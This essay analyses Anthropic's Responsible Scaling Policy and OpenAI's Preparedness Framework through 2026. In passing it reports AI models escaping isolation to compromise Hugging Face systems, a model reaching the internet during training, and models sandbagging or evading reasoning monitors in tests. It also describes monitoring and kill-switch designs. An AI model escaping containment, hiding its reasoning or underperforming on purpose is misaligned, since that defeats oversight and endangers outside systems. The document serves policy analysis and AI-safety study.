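The policy was a set of if-then commitments. Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. In its post announcing the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined these two levels in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. It promised instead to write the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below.

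Anthropic wrote that following this scheme of levels implied a commitment to pause scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if it became able to build them before it could meet the safety requirements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the sentence in a critique of the later changes (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

The first version also required Anthropic to test its models every three months and to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Karnofsky recommended this kind of buffer a year later.

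The text had one narrow exception. GovAI notes that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have fit that description.

### Looser terms before the rewrite

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year, and its log of policy updates (Anthropic 2026) lists several shortfalls. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that none of this had made its models noticeably more dangerous, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

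In October 2024, Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It doubled the testing interval to six months, removed the numerical margin, and replaced specified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic had reasonable grounds for these changes, since its staff had been running frequent tests when they could have been improving them, and nobody could confidently predict the right margin. But it is much easier for an outsider to check whether a company tested within three months than whether its argument is good.

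The same version widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection, and if this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
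|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, implied pause, narrow emergency clause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Arguments in place of fixed tests, wider clause about competitors |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds, no more promise to write the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider covered by the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause dropped, Risk Reports and Roadmap introduced |
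| 3.1 | April 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research clarified, freedom to pause spelled out |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power for an outside trust over external review |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons rewritten |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research rewritten, fewer staff sent full reports |

Anthropic made two of the changes shortly before the original commitments would have applied. At the end of March 2025 it gave up the promise to write the next level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees skilled enough to steal a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Later that month it activated ASL-3 for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. Under the original wording, Anthropic would have needed tests for ASL-4 by then.

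Anthropic says it changed the requirement on insiders because the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's protections, not from theft by a few skilled employees. That may well be right, but the company made the change just before it had to comply, and an outsider could not easily tell whether the reason was a better understanding of the threat or a wish to meet the deadline.

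### What the policy achieved at ASL-3

The activation was the policy's main success. To meet the standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy led it to build them by making safeguards a condition of launching a model. Nobody can know what the company would have done without the policy, but a rule that holds up a launch gives staff a strong reason to finish the safeguards.

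Anthropic was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution, so this commitment worked even though the trigger was unclear. The company reports that it could put ASL-3 in place by itself, at a reasonable cost to the business.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and GovAI counted 11 imitators by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union meanwhile began to require such documents. But when the imitators copied Anthropic's policy, nobody had yet had to obey its hardest provisions, so the number of imitators is little evidence of whether a company would actually pause.

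### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that language and the pause it implied.

The new text separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, the company promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. If a model can automate AI research, the company will pursue ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical development work, test its models for bad behaviour and publish the results.

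Anthropic now presents the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the industry. They include SL4, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND and meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had previously listed SL4 as a future requirement for itself. It also recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe, but does not promise to make one itself in every case.

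GovAI points out that existing protections did not get weaker. Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report violations, a yearly outside check on procedures, and a ban on contracts that would stop employees from raising safety concerns. But it gave up an obligation to have stronger safeguards ready for stronger models.

### From holding back to going ahead

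An appendix about competitors still commits Anthropic to some delays. It applies to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those able to compress into one year what would be two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate. Anthropic will delay such a model if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if every competitor with a similar model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay the model.

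| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the stricter safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | In an extreme emergency caused by a reckless bad actor |
| 2.0 | If a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 | Unless it had a clear lead, or all close competitors could show that their models were safe |

Version 3.0 changes what a company does by default when it lacks information about its competitors. Suppose two companies have the same policy and neither knows what the other is doing. Both hold back under the rule in version 2.0, because neither has evidence that the other has gone ahead, but both go ahead under version 3.0, because neither has strong evidence of a lead or of the other's safety. Companies in a race usually know little about each other's unreleased models, so the default will often decide the outcome. Anthropic expects that in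 many cases it will lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic's duty to delay when its competitors are safe resembles the conditional promise in the two-company game, where A holds back if B does. But in the game, B can see the promise and gains by matching it. Anthropic no longer has to delay if a single competitor is unsafe, even if all the others are safe.

### Were Anthropic's reasons foreseeable?

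Anthropic's main argument is the collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the rest do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic knew about competitors in 2023, since it wrote an emergency clause into the policy, and in 2024 it widened the clause to cover a rival that was overtaking it. The policy therefore already had the escape clause that the collective action problem made necessary.

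GovAI gives a better reason for not relying on the clause, and readers of the 2024 text could already have seen it. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to argue that its own model added little to the risk others were already imposing, and it would have had an incentive to argue this even when it was false.

Another reason is that some safeguards are beyond any one company. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber agencies. RAND considers it "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that the later levels of its own policy might require measures it could not take alone. It hoped that by the time it reached those levels, the danger would be obvious and governments would help.

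Governments did not help enough, or soon enough. According to Anthropic, politics shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and serious discussion of safety had yet to gain ground at the federal level. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, as saying that the company misjudged what the environment would look like. Few people could have predicted the details in 2023, but a policy that depended on government help should have included a plan for not getting it, and the plan it included was to pause. Anthropic also contributed a little to the delay by supporting only disclosure laws in those early years. GovAI argues that if regulation is the only solution to the collective action problem, the company should have pushed harder for it.

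Anthropic also found its test results far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still unclear, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models exist before the studies finish.

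The sixfold margin suggests that the drafters expected some uncertainty, and by October 2024 Anthropic knew that it could not measure that margin reliably. The ambiguity explains why the company found it hard to persuade others, because "we cannot rule it out" is a weak argument for expensive laws. It is less convincing as a reason to drop the pause, because Anthropic had dealt with the same ambiguity at ASL-3 by assuming the worst. At higher levels, the real obstacle was probably that precautions might make the company fall behind its competitors.

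Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper defined the if-then commitment, led the work on version 3.0. He was not at Anthropic when it made the original promise. He now argues that hard commitments distort a company's planning, because it has to work towards what it wrote down when it knew less, even if other work would reduce risk more. The three-month testing schedule is a fair example. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who wants to avoid a binding commitment can make this argument. Karnofsky's argument seems to me good against detailed instructions but weak against the general promise not to proceed when the risk is too high, since that promise left Anthropic free to choose how to reduce the risk.

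### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because the company ran the tests itself and would have borne the consequences. Canada's government faced a similar temptation over its actuary's pension forecast. This problem, too, was foreseeable in 2023, because it arises whenever a party judges its own compliance.

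The threshold for automating AI research was the hardest test of the policy. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to produce a case that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

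Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 along with the announcement. So it did not simply avoid the work, although the timing looks bad. The report was a much smaller burden than a pause, which may be why the company was willing to be cautious.

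Anthropic has since rewritten the remaining threshold twice. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years of progress happening in one, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, and at double the pace it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

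Under the July revision, AI tools that only offset a slowdown also do not cross the threshold. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed without the tools, and they restore it to that speed, they have doubled the pace, but the trend has not accelerated. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. Under the July wording, even a full doubling would not cross the threshold unless overall progress had also sped up. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

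Version 3.0 weakens the incentive to stay below a threshold by reducing the consequences of crossing it. Independent testing could also have weakened that incentive while keeping the pause in place. Anthropic responds that no well-established organisations or procedures yet exist for outside review on that scale.

### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise to tell the public more. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which sets out how its models might cause a catastrophe, what evidence it has, what safeguards are in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports also cover some models it uses only internally. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors, must both approve any report in which Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing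 to the risks that other developers impose anyway.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives much more detail than a statement that a model has passed its tests. It breaks the argument about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) into separate claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In one section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment.

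An outside expert can challenge such claims one by one, but Anthropic has to commission an external review only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the Trust can also demand a review, and it has to approve the reviewers. This makes external review more independent. In July, however, Anthropic stopped giving the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, citing the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. It now guarantees the complete report to at least 200 employees.

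The other replacement is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, though the company says it will try not to weaken one merely because it cannot meet it. It has met several so far. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects, and in October it completed a goal due in January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes that goal as an internal method that finds ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty program combined. The program pays outsiders for such discoveries.

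This fits the finding that soft commitments can help, as they did for students who signed a non-binding study agreement. But Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach and judged for itself whether it had reached them. None of the goals required it to give up a finished model.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also updated the Roadmap in October to include a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

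### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and calls it a "living document". Karnofsky says he expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. Mowshowitz nevertheless regards the rewrite as a broken promise, because people relied on the earlier text and Anthropic benefited from their trust.

He has some good evidence. When a critic complained that the policy's first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another commenter, Ruben Bloom, says that employees assured him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI, and that the company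 turned to the policy as its case for being safe after it abandoned that position. Hubinger maintains that he was only describing the conditions for pausing, not promising that they would never change.

Karnofsky has said he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who made important plans because of it. Habryka describes conversations that partly answer this, although they are one critic's recollections. GovAI also concludes that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

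Not all of the critics think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right, but wants the company held to account for making the promise. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly before it would have had to break the rule. His larger worry is that other companies will now trust such promises less and more readily excuse breaking their own.

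GovAI's researchers at first took a negative view of Anthropic's decision to drop the promise, but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last. They had doubted that the company would ever pause. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to high risk will alarm the public much less than a pause would have.

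Their list leaves out a time-limited pause. A company can stop for a few weeks without losing its place at the frontier, and Anthropic did so within months.

### Pauses without a promise

In late summer 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had suspended training of some unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the suspension followed two incidents made public in July, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already paused some of its training.

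In November Dario Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the main purpose was to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times adds that staff moved to security work during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 problems in internal systems. It also reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models.

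Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Anthropic accepted the delay without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Anthropic's February argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one.

These pauses are also some evidence against the idea that a company will pause only if it has bound itself to do so. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, and the company says there that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. But the company's leaders decide when such a pause begins, how long it lasts and whether it was long enough. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. By October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*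 (2026), he was crediting it with some good decisions that required sacrifice, but he doubted that its approach would be enough.

Along with the November delay, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow the process by which AI models speed up the development of their successors. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

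Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six waiting periods would then add 84 days in total.

The commitment is small, and Anthropic calls it an experiment, but it is easier to check than the 2023 promise. It starts when training ends, lasts 14 days and does not depend on what competitors do. Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier. The outside evaluators who now work inside the company could check whether it complies, if Anthropic lets them see how its researchers use each new model.

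## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI published its own if-then commitments, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. No model had triggered Anthropic's promise to pause by the time the company dropped it. A model did reach OpenAI's strictest threshold in August 2026, when the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI held back some of the work, tightened its safeguards and released the model within a month. A serious incident in July had already led it to pause some training, so its caution was not due to the framework alone.

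### Two versions of the framework

The first version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) graded models low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade, with protections in place, was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that grade was high or below.

According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first version also required tests at least every time effective compute doubled. The summary's writer liked the framework's structure but thought its thresholds were too high. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* pointed out that a model's risks can change a lot within a threefold increase in computing power, so OpenAI's frequent tests might be wiser than Anthropic's approach "if they're able to stick to it".

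OpenAI dropped the interval 16 months later. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests models before major releases, and earlier only if its forecasts suggest that they could pose a severe risk during development. Anthropic had loosened its own testing schedule six months before, so both companies weakened a rule that outsiders could easily check in their first big revisions.

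In the second version, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, saying that many of its risks need a society-wide response. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that no such response could cope with persuasion at the level OpenAI had earlier called critical.

Three areas remained, each with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

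| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
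| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At the Critical threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes in some detail the security that a High model needs, but it contains no Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. Anthropic had likewise left its upper safety levels for later.

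### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but the group also weighs other evidence, so no score triggers anything by itself. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

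The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without consulting it. A board committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse decisions. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so the people it restrains can also rewrite it.

It also matters who runs the tests, as the dismissal of Canada's Chief Actuary showed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for them. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

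The framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which also covered a competitor that was only about to cross a threshold. If OpenAI does not know what its competitors are doing, its safeguards stay in place. But the clause lets the least careful developer set the minimum level of protection. Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and one reckless competitor at 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 even if every other company stayed at 8, provided it judged the extra risk to be small. The more dangerous the competitor already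 is, the easier that judgement is to defend. OpenAI's posts about Astra do not invoke the clause.

### August 2026

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, in July 2026 OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. None of the models had a Critical rating, so the framework's strictest rules did not apply to them.

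OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one and let them resume when they met new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results.

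Astra played no part in the incident. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and from experts' assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company imposed stricter security requirements on Astra, paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet them, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

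On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause and said that the largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. Before July, the company monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, simple detectors check each word or fragment a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

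That is a small if-then commitment, and it is better than most because the default under uncertainty is to stop, unlike in Anthropic's current policy on competitors. The people on call also don't need anyone to agree that a model is dangerous before they stop.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A job that uses 1,000 hours of processor time to run a model would therefore need another 200 hours for monitoring. The estimate excludes the computing power used to update the model during training, so the total rises by less than 20 per cent. Monitoring adds this burden to every job, whereas the burden of a pause ends when work resumes.

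The same post said OpenAI would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework because it needed a broader approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite.

### The grounds for releasing Astra

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. The model scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In trials led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

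OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company said that Astra's safeguards did. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features at first.

OpenAI gave evidence on both dangers it had identified. To test for misuse, it tried to trick its models into helping with attacks. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. To test whether the models would act without permission, OpenAI set very hard tasks that a model could avoid by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

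These are large improvements, but the posts announcing the release give no pass marks. The framework tells staff to set a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard. Without knowing those standards, an outsider can't say whether 91.5 per cent was the level OpenAI had required or simply the level Astra reached. It also leaves a good deal for the other safeguards to do. If refusal were the only protection and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be

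1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or 59 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also screens requests and restricts risky accounts, so this is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed.

Another safeguard, the monitors that rely partly on the model's written reasoning, had become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without detection, and when they told it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors. Under ordinary conditions, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

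OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. As models get better at hiding what they can do, "we cannot rule it out" will probably become a more common result.

### The September pause and the November rules

On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet during training. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It had also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

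OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed the gap was closed and retested the system. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days.

A failed assumption may make a better trigger than a capability threshold. The company had written down what had to be true for the training to be safe, and it stopped when that was no longer true. It didn't have to decide how dangerous the model was or what the model could help a novice do. The method works only for assumptions that someone thought to write down and that fail visibly.

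OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as a goal, since no AI developer can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Campbell's (2026) *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported the next change, which OpenAI announced in October.

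On 18 November, OpenAI brought the new rules together in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review before it moves from one stage to the next. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

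OpenAI's kill switch for stopping jobs failed in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a replacement that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the control system goes down.

Deciding to halt a job takes much longer than halting it. Under the August rules, the monitoring system was meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous job could run for an hour before the 35-second halt began. The automatic stop removes most of that delay, but only when a model reaches the internet.

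### How much did the written rule cause?

The framework probably had little to do with the two-week pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July, after the Hugging Face incident became public, but OpenAI did not reach its finding on Astra until August. In its 18 August post, the company gave both as reasons for slowing down, but in its September post it linked the pause only to the incident. Anthropic, which by then had no commitment to pause, also suspended some training that summer. An alarming incident seems to be enough to make a company pause training for a few weeks, even without a rule requiring it.

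| Date | What OpenAI did | Part played by the framework |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Stopped risky research jobs and paused some training for two weeks | Little or none |
| 7 August | Tightened security for Astra and paused work that fell short of it | Direct |
| August | Kept the largest training run on hold until the 28th | Partial, since the incident was also a reason |
| 3 September | Released Astra with limited access to its cyber features | Direct, since it had to judge the safeguards sufficient |
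| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training after a model reached the internet | None directly |
| 18 November | Published rules for each stage of a model's life | None directly, since the rules go further |

The framework's own effect is clearest in how OpenAI treated Astra differently from other models. After July, the company monitored all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Once it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it extended monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. For the same reason, it required the strictest level of security for work on Astra. OpenAI might have taken these steps without a threshold, but the timing and the company's stated reason suggest that the threshold prompted them.

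The effect of outside pressure is harder to isolate. In July, employees of AI companies had petitioned for a way to slow down, and Condon describes pressure from lawmakers and technology experts. The September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed several other incidents involving its agents. OpenAI gave the failed assumption as its reason, but a company in a scandal also has reason to be seen to act. President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", so the pressure did not come from the White House.

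The framework also created some of the publicity. If a company says only that its new model is very good at finding software flaws, the statement could pass for an advertisement. It becomes news when the company adds that the model may have reached the level it called Critical three years earlier, and people then ask what the company promised to do at that level. A published threshold can put pressure on a company in this way even if nobody can enforce it.

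OpenAI also acted before it was sure. It tightened security on 7 August, 25 days before it confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for confirmation, the stricter controls would have begun two days before the release. The framework calls for extra caution with models that OpenAI expects to reach the threshold, and for work on safeguards before any formal finding. Acting early provides the buffer that Karnofsky recommended, which here covered almost all the time between the first warning and the release.

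### Was OpenAI bound?

There is a good case that the framework worked as an if-then commitment should. OpenAI defined a danger in advance, looked for it, found it and added safeguards at what it called "great cost" to its research. The definition of Critical cyber capability it applied to Astra matches the one it published in April 2025 almost word for word. OpenAI kept its threshold when a valuable model reached it, whereas Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for automating AI research as its models approached it.

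Critics argue that a rule doesn't bind a company if the company decides what the rule requires once the condition arises. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, had warned that the text said little about how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The events of August support that criticism. The framework said to halt development until a Critical standard existed, and OpenAI had not written one. OpenAI announced new controls along with its finding on Astra, and stopped only the work that did not meet them. It kept its rule if those controls counted as the missing standard. But readers of the 2025 text had reason to expect the standard to appear in an updated framework, and if that was required, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until the standard appeared there.

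The halt also never had its full effect, because OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. By the time of the declaration, it already considered its safeguards good enough. This timing may have been innocent, since confirming the finding took time and the company had been acting with caution meanwhile. But a company that controls the date of the formal finding can always delay it until the safeguards are ready.

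The announced rewrite is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it might seem, because every change so far has added precautions, such as more monitoring, offline training and reviews between stages. Most people would want a company to tighten its rule after an accident. But OpenAI's leaders can loosen the rule by the same procedure. If loosening it had required an outsider's consent, OpenAI could still have done everything it did in 2026, and the commitment would have been more valuable to everyone else.

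OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework by early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, which called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. In late September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and it published the November rules as a post on its website. The latest published version is therefore still the April 2025 text, which states that OpenAI has no Critical model and expects to update the framework before it gets one.

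The episode is fairly good evidence that a threshold written in advance can make a company act sooner and on weaker evidence than it otherwise would. It is much less informative about whether a company would accept a long halt. Only 27 days passed between the first announcement about Astra and its release, and OpenAI never had to hold back a model it wanted to sell while a competitor sold a similar one. OpenAI has since called for shared limits on the pace of development, which would make such a halt less costly.

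The Critical threshold for AI self-improvement would be a much harder test. The framework's example is a generation of progress that takes four weeks. Restricting outside customers, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber features, would do little, because the danger comes from the company's own use of the model. The rule would require OpenAI to halt development just when the model gave the company its greatest advantage over competitors.

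## Joint pledges by AI companies

A company that pauses alone risks falling behind, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise. A joint pledge could remove that risk, but only if each company's restraint depends on the others', as in the two-company game in the first section. AI companies have signed two large joint pledges, at the White House in 2023 and around a summit in Seoul in 2024, but in neither did any company's promise depend on whether the others kept theirs.

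### The White House commitments

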